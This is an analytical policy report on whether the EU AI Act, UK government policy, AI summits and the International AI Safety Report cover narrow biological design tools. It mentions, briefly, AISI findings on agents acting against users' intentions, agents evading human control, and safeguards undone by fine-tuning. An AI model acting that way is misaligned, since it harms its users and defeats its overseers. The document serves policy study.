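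The older route covers high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or is such a product itself. It can also be high-risk if its provider intends it for a listed use. The list includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border control, but not the design of proteins or chemicals. A protein model inside a diagnostic device could qualify under the medical device rules, but the checks would then concern patient safety.

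Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its provider gives in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses the provider did not intend, and such misuse does not make a system high-risk. A program sold for finding medicines therefore stays off the list even if everyone knows it could find poisons. The Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 is stricter with general systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that a system its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider rules out the high-risk uses. The high-risk uses are still those on the list.

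The newer route covers general-purpose AI models, defined as those that can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". All providers of these models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

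These stricter duties are the closest thing in the Act to the frontier AI rules proposed in 2023, and a narrow model cannot trigger them. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can add models below that figure, but only general-purpose ones, so it could not designate a protein design model, however dangerous, unless it first accepted that the model was general.

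The legislators were aware of the risk from biological weapons, since Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, repeats the G7 code's warning about barriers to entry almost word for word. But the warning applies only to general-purpose models.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have more to do with supply chains than with weapons. In its guidelines on the scope of these rules, the Commission explains that general-purpose models have a special role because so many other products depend on them. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model needs to know how that model works. This is a good reason to regulate a widely used language model, but a weak reason to regulate a protein design tool, even a dangerous one, because few other products depend on it.

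### The research exemption

Many biological design tools come from universities, and the Act exempts much of their work. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the exemptions as they stood in July 2026. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. The exemptions are meant to support innovation, respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research, according to the EU AI Act's *Recital 25*.

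Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts only systems whose "sole" purpose is scientific research and development. A chatbot does not become exempt when a biologist uses it to plan experiments, because its developer made it for many purposes. Under the same recital, other systems used in research remain subject to the Act. A protein design tool that a university builds for other scientists is much more likely to be exempt. Commercial drug-discovery software is harder to classify. The search for a new medicine is certainly research and development, but the Act does not define "scientific research" or specify how far the term extends into industry.

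A laboratory could also lose the research exemption by making its work public. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, a 2025 paper, warns that a research demo on a website can count as an AI system under the Act. Losing the exemption would usually change very little for a protein design tool, though, because the tool would still be neither high-risk nor general-purpose, and its makers would have few or no duties.

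### How the Commission classifies specialised models

The Act does not specify how wide a "wide range" of tasks has to be. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

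The figure comes from a recital that treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, as general. By the usual formula, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10²³ operations after about 17 trillion tokens:

10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³ tokens

The Commission first proposed 10²² operations, according to a comparison of the draft and final texts in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). Its examples of models below 10²³ came from academic groups and research non-profits. The Commission considered these models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover, so it raised the figure.

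The American order had used the same number, 10²³, as its reporting threshold for biological models, but the second half of the EU test excludes most biological models however much compute they used. The Commission chose language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and believed that no other type of output gives it such a wide range of abilities. Without this condition, a protein model as large as ESM-2 might have counted as general-purpose under the recital about a billion parameters.

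Either half of the test can misclassify a model, so the Commission allows exceptions. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose even if it passes, and an unusually versatile model may be general-purpose even if it fails.

The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations to predict weather patterns or simulate physical systems. This model was trained with ten times the required compute, but the Commission concludes that it is not general-purpose because it doesn't generate language, images or video and does only a narrow set of tasks. In another example, a speech transcription model trained with the same amount of compute passes the test because it produces text, but the Commission still excludes it because it can only transcribe.

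None of the Commission's examples is biological. The table applies the same reasoning to three models from biology and general science, alongside three of the Commission's examples.

| Model | Over 10²³ operations? | Language, images or video? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on broad internet text (Commission's example) | Yes, 10²⁴ | Yes | Likely |
| Speech transcription model (Commission's example) | Yes, 10²⁴ | Yes | No, too narrow |
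| Weather model (Commission's example) | Yes, 10²⁴ | No | No |
| ESM3 | Yes, over 10²⁴ | No | Almost certainly not |
| RFdiffusion | No | No | No |
| Galactica-120B | Yes | Yes | Probably |

A lawyer could argue that ESM3 generates text, because it writes proteins as strings of letters and the Commission counts computer code as text. But the Commission singled out language because it can be used to explain ideas and answer questions, which a string of amino acids cannot do. The better argument for including ESM3 would be the exception for versatile models, since ESM3 works with the sequence, structure and function of proteins. However, the Commission's examples of narrow models suggest that it would not treat several jobs within one science as a wide range of distinct tasks.

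By contrast, the EU guidelines cover models like Galactica because they are trained on text, and that same training text probably kept Galactica out of the American order. The EU test therefore works better for general models that have learned a lot of biology, while the American test works better for models that have learned only biology.

The guidelines are more lenient when someone adapts an existing model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. For a language model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²³ operations, more than half the estimated total for xTrimoPGLM-100B. A laboratory could therefore train a language model extensively on proteins without taking on those duties.

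### The amendments of 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify it and give companies more time. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays the rules for the listed high-risk uses until December 2027 and those for regulated products until August 2028. It does not change the research exemptions or the definitions of general-purpose models and systemic risk. The 10²³ figure still applied when Mayer Brown reviewed the rules in July 2026. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules for general-purpose models.

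The amendment did add a ban aimed at one harmful capability, in both narrow and general systems. It prohibits companies from putting AI systems on the market that create child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, such as a small "nudification" app. It also covers other systems, such as a large image generator, if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken adequate precautions.

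A similar test would fit the drug-discovery experiment much better than the list of high-risk uses does. Toxic molecules have been a foreseeable result of such software since Urbina and colleagues published their experiment in 2022. The new ban does not apply when misuse requires "significant technical modification", so lawyers might still argue over whether reversing a program's scoring is significant. The European Union justified the ban by citing the spread of nudification apps and the harm they had already done, especially to women. Nobody had shown comparable harm from a biological design tool, and the amendment contains no equivalent rule for biology or chemistry.

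## The UK government's separate category for narrow AI in 2024

Three months after the Bletchley summit, the UK government gave narrow AI its own category but proposed no new duties for the people who build it. It did so in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the response by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to a consultation on the government's AI white paper. DSIT thought existing regulators were more likely to be able to deal with narrow systems than with general ones. That is probably true of most narrow systems, but no British regulator appears to have power over the release of a biological design tool.

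### Three categories of AI

In *UK government develops its AI regulation framework*, the law firm Ropes & Gray points out that DSIT sorted AI systems by capability, whereas the EU AI Act sorts them by risk.

| Category | Definition | Expected performance |
|---|---|---|
| Highly capable general-purpose AI | Foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed today's most advanced models | From novice to expert, sometimes superhuman |
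| Highly capable narrow AI | Foundation models that can do a narrow set of tasks, usually in one field such as biology, and match or exceed today's most advanced models | Generally superhuman at those tasks |
| Agentic AI | Systems that can complete long tasks with many steps, using tools such as the internet, coding software and narrow AI models | Not specified |

Under the second definition, a narrow system has to match the most advanced models, presumably at its own tasks. The Bletchley Declaration had left open whether this was required.

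Unlike the summit's diagram, however, the 2024 definition does not include danger as a criterion. It covers a harmless protein model if that model is the best in its field, but excludes an older tool that could still contribute to harm. DSIT mentioned danger only later in the document, where it wrote that narrow systems with "potentially dangerous capabilities" may need a different set of measures.

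DSIT's phrase "a narrow set of tasks" seems to mean any number of tasks within one field. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that some of these tools can do a wide range of biological tasks and others only one, such as predicting protein structures. Both kinds would count as narrow under DSIT's wording.

The category includes only foundation models. ESM-2 and xTrimoPGLM fit that description, but the drug-discovery program that Urbina and colleagues redirected towards toxic molecules probably does not, because its makers built it only to propose and score molecules. That experiment was still DSIT's main evidence about the misuse of specialised software. DSIT cited it twice, once to show that someone could misuse a drug-discovery model to create harmful compounds and once to show that AI could help design weapons.

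Agentic AI overlaps with the other two categories. Most agents run on a general-purpose model, and DSIT listed narrow models among the tools they can use. The summit guide had already warned about this combination. DSIT proposed no separate duties for agents and expected any rules for developers of general-purpose models to address the risks of AI acting on its own.

### Why the duties would apply only to general-purpose developers

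In February 2024, DSIT expected every country to need binding rules eventually and described what British ones might look like, though it did not propose a law. The rules would apply to the few companies that build the most powerful general-purpose systems. To identify these companies, the government would forecast each model's capabilities from its training compute and tests in risky subject areas, and adjust the thresholds as AI advanced. The duties could include openness about training data, risk management, corporate governance standards and steps to prevent misuse or bias.

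One reason for choosing these developers was that they "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities". British law usually applies to the organisation that uses an AI system. DSIT illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool, which another company has built on a foreign foundation model trained on biased employment records. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, and she claims discrimination. The law would commonly hold the accountancy firm responsible, though the firm is poorly placed to find or fix the bias. The foundation model's developer could fix it but would probably not be liable. *UK government sets out approach to AI regulation*, a commentary by the law firm Cooley, therefore describes the proposed duties as filling a gap in existing regulation.

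DSIT also argued that general-purpose systems cut across the responsibilities of different regulators. If a hospital and a recruitment agency depended on the same model, one flaw could cause harm in both places without any single regulator being responsible for the model. It considered narrow systems "more likely" to come under an existing regulator that could deal with them effectively.

The recruitment example, like the EU's argument about supply chains, has little to do with weapons, and part of it also applies to specialised models. A university that publishes a protein design tool is also one step removed from whoever uses it, and its legal responsibility for misuse by a stranger is at least as unclear as a chatbot company's. The case for a different approach to narrow AI therefore depends mainly on the argument about existing regulators.

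DSIT wrote that the government might need to give developers of narrow AI new responsibilities in future, in response to new technology, different risks or further analysis of who is accountable for AI. It also promised to keep gathering evidence on whether narrow systems need a different approach, but set no deadline for a decision.

Before passing any law, the government would have to conclude that existing legal powers were inadequate, that it could not rely on all the relevant developers to carry out voluntary measures, and that a law would significantly reduce the risk without unduly harming innovation and competition. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, objected that these conditions were too broad to give the government a clear target. It asked for a roadmap with deadlines, though only for laws on general-purpose systems.

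The condition about voluntary measures was especially hard to apply to biology. Before the summit, the government had asked seven frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies, and all seven did. DSIT described no similar request to the developers of biological design tools, so it had no voluntary measures from them to judge.

### Which regulator could stop the release of a biological design tool?

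Suppose a British university has built a powerful protein design tool and plans to publish the weights. In 2024 DSIT asked 13 regulators and the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which is part of a government department, to explain their approach to AI by the end of April. Most of these bodies, such as the regulators of schools, banks and energy companies, have nothing to do with biology. The table shows the ones whose work is closest to biology, along with the government's export control officials, who were not among those asked.

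| Body | What it can regulate | Could it stop the university publishing the tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Safety Executive | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens and genetically modified organisms | Apparently not, because publishing software is not laboratory work |
| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Medicines and medical devices | Only if the tool is a medical device |
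| Information Commissioner's Office | The use of personal data | Only if the tool involves personal data, such as identifiable patients' genomes |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards | The safety of consumer products | Apparently not |
| Export control officials | Sensitive goods, software and technical information sent abroad | Probably not, because the rules generally exempt software in the public domain |

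Criminal law does not fill the gap either. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence to develop or acquire biological agents for hostile purposes. It could apply to someone who used the tool to make a weapon, but not to a university that published it for research.

DSIT's claim is much more convincing for other narrow systems. DSIT's response cites a foundation model that detects disease from images of the retina. If a company sold that model for diagnosing patients, it would be a medical device, and the medicines regulator can order unsafe devices off the market. The model's purpose determines which regulator is responsible, and the main danger is that it will misdiagnose patients. But a protein design tool can be dangerous because it works well, and checks on the quality of medicines or devices would not reveal that danger.

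The government could reply that it does not need to control the software if it controls the later steps. Someone who wants to turn a design into a physical agent needs a laboratory and usually synthetic DNA, and DSIT named DNA screening as a priority for 2024. However, British laboratory inspectors have no power over someone who downloads the tool abroad, and design tools could weaken DNA screening, as Sandbrink had warned. Relying on later controls may still be the best policy, but that is a different argument from saying a regulator is already responsible for the tool.

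DSIT promised in the same document to look for gaps in regulators' powers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed more specifically that DSIT regularly assess the risks from the whole range of biological tools, using scientific literature and outside experts. It also wanted public money for research into safeguards, such as making tools refuse to produce harmful sequences or limiting some capabilities to approved users.

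### What the AI Safety Institute has tested

The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the UK government set up in November 2023, was the government body best placed to examine narrow AI with dangerous capabilities. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government wrote that the institute would focus on "the most advanced current AI capabilities and any future developments". This wording does not require a model to be general, so the best protein design software could qualify. The institute's scope also included open-source systems, and its first testing priority was dual-use capabilities, including those in biology and chemistry.

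The institute was not a regulator. It could test a model but not stop its release, and it took no responsibility for release decisions. If it found a dangerous capability, it would work with the rest of government and ask the developer to add safeguards.

In practice, AISI has mostly tested general-purpose models. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (AISI, 2024) reported its first technical results that May, covering the cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities of leading models. AISI became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its blog posts from 2024 to 2026 include tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos Preview, the Chinese model Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra. Many of the posts are about hacking or about agents that act against their users' intentions.

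The institute's biological tests have followed the same pattern. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that non-experts with access to AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a difficult virology task as those using only the internet. This suggests that AI models lower barriers for non-experts, but it doesn't show whether specialised tools increase the maximum possible harm.

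The institute was interested in specialised models from early on. Under its original name, it advertised for a *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models* with expertise in AI for engineering biology or chemistry. By 2026 it was recruiting again, for a *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*. Its first blog posts mainly about specialised biological models appear to be two published on 26 October 2026, almost three years after its founding.

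The first, AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), examines a safeguard for protein models that anyone can download. Developers remove data on dangerous subjects before training, so the model never learns from it. This should be harder to undo than safeguards added after training, and some developers have cited it as a reason they can safely publish their weights. AISI found that filtering was effective and mainly weakened the abilities it was meant to weaken. But the protection did not necessarily hold after fine-tuning, so a developer who relies on filtering alone could still publish a model that others can make dangerous.

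Some developers of specialised biological AI tools withhold their code or data, partly to prevent misuse. The second study, AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), introduces ReproBAIT, a test built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio that measures how well general AI agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. AISI expects agents to get better at this as they improve at coding and research. If agents can rebuild these tools, keeping a dangerous one private will offer less protection, and a government that wants to control specialised tools will also have to monitor the general models that can build them.

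Neither study tested the safety of another developer's biological model before release, as the institute has done with Claude and o1. Lack of access does not fully explain this, because most biological models are public and the institute could test them after release without anyone's permission. It may have done so privately, since it planned to share results only where that was safe. The institute still describes its chemical and biological team as working on risks "associated with frontier AI systems", which in British usage usually means general-purpose ones.

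### Legislation since 2024

The Conservatives lost power in July 2024 before legislating. The new Labour government said in that month's King's Speech that it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful AI models. By early December 2026, it had not introduced such a bill. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

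The government has instead turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is meant to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that ministers would consider using the bill and related rules to deal with serious AI incidents, near misses and agents that evade human control. A week later the government tabled an amendment that, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, would help officials find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with the details left to later regulations.

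The amendment may be broader than that description suggests. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would give the government very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Even on that reading, its purpose is cyber security, so it might well cover a specialised program that finds software flaws, but probably not a protein design tool.

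MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wanted the government to do much more. On 18 November, their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's approach, including the lack of any legal right to test models or power to stop a dangerous release. The committee distinguished frontier AI from conventional tools by its ability to "serve many purposes", which would leave out biological design tools. Some of the committee's proposals would still suit these tools. It called for stronger safeguards where a release is irreversible, as when a tool's weights are published, and for a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, which the summary does not limit to general models.

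On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a new law on frontier AI and said that independent testing before release should not be legally required. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reports that he was concerned Britain might lose access to the most advanced models. Officials also feared that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if there were a new regulator.

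These concerns are serious for chatbots from a few American companies but hardly apply to biological tools that anyone can download. A British law on those tools would have a different weakness, because researchers could still get similar ones from abroad. But it could cover tools developed in Britain, where Google DeepMind created AlphaFold. The government has so far preferred to pay for defences. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to protect the country against biological threats.

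## The move to general-purpose AI in later summits and the international safety report

Britain and South Korea co-chaired the next AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Three months earlier, the British government had given highly capable narrow AI its own category, but none of the texts from Seoul mentions narrow AI. The most specific of them, a set of promises by 16 organisations, applies only to general-purpose models and systems. The declarations from Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 cover AI in general and focus mostly on spreading its benefits.

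The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley, now called the International AI Safety Report, has focused on general-purpose AI in all three editions. But it counts many biological models as general-purpose, so it covers much more biology than that focus suggests.

### What governments agreed in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) contains all three texts. Brazil, China and Ireland had joined the Bletchley Declaration but are not listed in the ministers' statement.

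The leaders recognised "the particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. Neither they nor the ministers defined "frontier AI". The Bletchley Declaration had counted some narrow AI as part of the frontier, and the leaders wrote that they were building on the work done at Bletchley. If they kept the Bletchley meaning, the developer of a leading protein design model shares this responsibility.

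The leaders and ministers at the Seoul summit probably no longer counted narrow AI as frontier AI. The leaders used the term in the same sentence as a reference to the companies' commitments, which define frontier AI as general-purpose. The ministers described the interim edition of the safety report as work on "the risks associated with frontier AI", and that edition excludes narrow AI. This is an inference from the wording, since no Seoul text announces a change of scope.

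The ministers described one dangerous capability that a specialised model could have, the ability to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. They recognised that this could pose severe risks. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, listed work on thresholds for such risks first among the summit's results. Unlike the G7 code, the ministers' statement does not mention lower barriers to entry, so it could cover help for skilled groups as well as novices. It does not cover help for states, which was one of Sandbrink's worries about design tools.

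However, the ministers applied this test only to "frontier AI models or systems". They limited their other plans, including outside evaluations and thresholds for severe risk, in the same way. An evaluation could still cover a protein design tool indirectly, because the criteria may include "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated". An evaluator could test a chatbot with the tool attached, but would have no reason to test the tool by itself.

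Some passages are broader. The ministers wanted to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks", and the leaders supported the G7 code, which probably covers the best protein models. The governments at Seoul therefore did not rule out action on specialised systems, but all their detailed plans were for frontier AI.

### The companies' definition

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments leave much less room for interpretation. AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, includes the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The 16 original signatories included all nine companies that had agreed at Bletchley to government testing, as well as Samsung Electronics, IBM, the Chinese company Zhipu and others. None of the 16 was mainly a biology company. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the change log of the UK government's *Frontier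 AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each organisation promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and explain how the organisation would stay below them. Each organisation also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

The signatories limited frontier AI to "highly capable general-purpose AI models or systems" that are at least as good as the best existing ones. They added that all references to AI models or systems in the text mean "frontier AI models or systems only". Their definition is almost identical to the British one from 2023 and omits the narrow AI that the Bletchley Declaration had added.

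The exclusion mattered most for Google, the signatory with the best-known biological models. Under the usual meaning of "general-purpose", Google did not have to set a threshold for AlphaFold 3, which its subsidiary DeepMind helped create. But the interim safety report, which the British government published four days before the Commitments, lists AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose AI. Google could have adopted that wider meaning, but nothing in the Commitments suggests that the signatories intended it.

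The Commitments more easily cover a design tool connected to a chatbot, because they apply to whole systems and require companies to consider foreseeable misuse. A company that lets its chatbot run protein design software should therefore assess what users could do with the two together.

### The network of safety institutes

The annex to the Seoul Declaration has the widest scope of the Seoul texts. In it, the leaders stated a "shared ambition" to build an international network of bodies that research and test AI safety. The US, Japan and Singapore had already followed Britain in launching institutes, according to a UK government press release.

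The annex describes the institutes' work as research, testing and guidance for "commercially and publicly available AI systems", without mentioning frontier or general-purpose AI. This wording could include a protein design tool that a university has put online. The leaders also suggested that the institutes share information about models and jointly create tests and datasets, both of which would be useful for biological tools.

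The network's founding text therefore did not require its members to concentrate on chatbots, though the British institute mostly did.

### Paris and New Delhi

The statement from the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 had a wider scope than the Commitments, which were limited to the most capable general models. It covers civil uses of AI and opens with the rapid development of "AI technologies", according to Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its priorities include labour markets, sustainability and international cooperation, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

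The Paris summit shifted attention from AI's risks toward its benefits. A few days before it began, Transformer's *Leaked* published details of a draft summit statement, dated 30 January, that "barely mentions AI risks", and quoted experts who called it a "wasted opportunity". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers at the summit emphasized AI's benefits more than its potential harms. China was among the roughly 60 signatories. Business Standard reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign.

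The Paris summit was also the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks, and ministers had hoped to have proposals on thresholds ready by then. The Montreal institute thought that the change of tone made the future of the Commitments uncertain. But the companies continued their work, and 12 of them published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Efforts to manage severe risks from general-purpose models continued mainly through company policies and safety institutes, while the summits turned to other topics.

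The New Delhi summit went further in the same direction. It was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The preamble to the *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026, Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy) states that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". The declaration's seven pillars include wider access to AI resources, economic growth, science, and secure and trusted systems (Bhavsar, 2026, *AI Impact Summit 2026*), so safety remained one subject among several. The US, the UK and China all endorsed the principles, which are voluntary according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*.

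India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the 2026 safety report that for India and the Global South, AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion". Vaishnaw wanted responsible openness of AI models and fair access to computing power and data. These priorities help explain why a summit in New Delhi would spend less time on catastrophic risk, but they are unrelated to whether a dangerous model is narrow or general.

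| Text | AI it concerns | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | AI in general, with a special responsibility for developers of "frontier AI" | Safety, innovation and inclusivity |
| Seoul annex on safety science, May 2024 | Commercially and publicly available AI | Cooperation between safety institutes |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | AI in general, with detailed plans for "frontier AI" | Severe risks, innovation and inclusivity |
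| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | General-purpose AI only | Severe risks |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Civil uses of AI | Inclusion and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | AI in general | Shared benefits and development |

Only the Commitments are expressly limited to general-purpose AI. The Paris and New Delhi declarations literally cover a protein design tool, but the summits were no longer mainly about problems like the risk that someone might use such a tool to make a weapon.

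### How the safety report's scope was set

The safety report's restriction to general-purpose AI dates from the Bletchley summit. On 2 November 2023, one day after governments agreed to the Declaration with its narrow AI clause, the summit's chair announced a review of research on "frontier AI models", which in British usage meant general-purpose models. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) calls this a "narrowly defined scope". It presents the review as part of the Declaration's commitment to understand frontier AI risks but does not mention narrow AI.

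The rules that followed, in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), were less restrictive. They gave the subject as "advanced AI systems" without defining the term. Yoshua Bengio, as chair, had the final say on scope, after advice from a panel nominated by the United Nations and the governments at Bletchley. He could therefore have included dangerous narrow systems. In the interim edition, he thanked the panel for "initially shaping the report's scope", so the choice was not his alone.

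The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) covers only "general-purpose AI". Its introduction describes narrow AI as trained for "a very limited task" and excludes it because the report was written in a "limited timeframe" and focused on the field where progress had been fastest and the risks were less studied. The report adds that narrow AI can also be "highly relevant from a risk and safety perspective". It gives the examples of biased hiring, car crashes, harmful medical advice and autonomous weapons, which it says other forums were covering.

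The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025, repeats most of this passage. It again gives fast progress and less-studied risks as the reasons for the limit, but no longer mentions a lack of time. The writing team had another seven months and the number of contributing experts had grown from 75 to 96, but the report still excluded narrow AI, so time was evidently not the decisive reason. The introduction adds that the scope of future editions was "not yet decided".

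The 2026 edition covers AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks "across different contexts" and concentrates on "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio wrote in the foreword that this focus followed "extensive consultation". He thought careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower scope would complement the work of a new United Nations scientific panel. The change narrowed the range of risks without restricting the kinds of AI covered. The report dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered, but kept biological weapons.

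Bengio and colleagues support this focus by quoting the Bletchley Declaration's statement that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI". The quotation omits the next words, which define the frontier as including some narrow AI.

| Edition | Stated subject | Reasons for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | General-purpose AI | Little time, fastest progress, less-studied risks |
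| January 2025 | General-purpose AI | Fastest progress, less-studied risks |
| February 2026 | General-purpose AI and its "emerging risks" | For emerging risks: high uncertainty, and avoiding overlap with the UN panel |

The two reasons in the 2025 edition are sensible for most narrow AI. Researchers had studied biased hiring software for years, and regulators already dealt with car safety. The reasons are much weaker for biology. Epoch AI had found that the compute used for biological sequence models was growing about as fast as for language models, and the risks of these models were not well understood. The 2025 edition itself describes efforts to limit the misuse of biological and chemical models as "rare and underdeveloped" compared with those for language models.

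### How biological models count as general-purpose

The safety report still covers many of these models, because its definition of "general-purpose" is wider than the British government's had been. In the interim edition, a model qualifies if it can perform a wide variety of tasks within one field, "like structural biology", and it doesn't have to work with more than one type of data.

In October 2023, British officials left AlphaGo, AlphaFold and DALL·E 3 out of their discussion paper because they considered them too narrow. The interim edition of the international safety report lists DALL·E 3 and AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose, and the 2025 edition adds AlphaFold2. Of the three systems left out in 2023, only AlphaGo is still clearly narrow, so the move to general-purpose AI was partly a change in which systems people called general.

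The 2025 edition explains the decision on AlphaFold2. DeepMind designed the model for a single task, but other researchers fine-tuned it for many more, such as predicting how proteins interact. The edition acknowledges "substantial debate" among AI researchers and biologists about when a scientific model becomes general-purpose. It also lists both AlphaFold 3 and GPT-4o as examples of AI that is "at least as capable" as the most advanced general-purpose systems. For AlphaFold 3, which cannot write text, this description makes sense only if the comparison is with other models in its own field.

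The line between general-purpose and narrow AI is hard to apply consistently. The interim edition's chapter on capabilities classes models that generate new proteins as general-purpose, but its section on misuse includes tools that "generate novel proteins" among narrow AI. The two passages have a source in common. The 2026 edition describes general-purpose AI as not specialised for one "function or domain", but its examples include four models that work only with biological data: AlphaFold 3, Amplify, CellFM and Evo 2. A note explains that such models qualify because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks.

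The same model can therefore be general-purpose in one document and narrow in another. The 2025 edition discusses ESM3, EvolutionaryScale's large protein model, as an example of progress in general-purpose AI, but ESM3 is almost certainly not general-purpose under the European Commission's guidelines. Including ESM3 is easier to accept in a scientific survey than in a law, because a survey places no legal duties on the companies whose models it discusses. But a policymaker who reads that general-purpose AI can help design proteins could wrongly assume that a law on general-purpose AI covers the models that do this.

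### Specialised tools used by general systems

The safety report discusses tools that are still narrow mainly when general-purpose systems use them. British officials had given such use as a reason for putting narrow AI on the Bletchley agenda, and the report's three editions show how quickly it became more practical.

In May 2024, the interim edition of the safety report described the integration of language models with narrow tools as "limited". Language models could already use some chemistry software and direct laboratory robots, but narrow tools still required specialist expertise. The report said it was uncertain how closer integration would affect misuse. By January 2025, developers were connecting chatbots and AI agents to some design tools so that users could request designs in plain language, though doing this effectively still took technical knowledge. In February 2026, Bengio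 and colleagues wrote that general-purpose agents "can now operate more specialised tools", which makes the tools easier for less skilled people to use.

According to the 2026 edition, there is little research on how much easier the tools have become to use, or on whether novices or experts benefit more. Evaluators also tend to test one tool at a time, which shows little about a project in which an agent uses several.

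The safety report also draws on evidence about narrow tools used without a chatbot. The interim edition mentions them under the heading "Increasing the ceiling of capabilities", which is Sandbrink's argument about design tools. The 2025 edition includes a specialised model in a chart of dangerous biological capabilities, alongside language models and general-purpose biological models. The 2026 edition cites the Urbina experiment as an early sign of the risk from "narrower chemical and biological tools". The exclusion of narrow AI has therefore had little effect on the report's coverage of biology.

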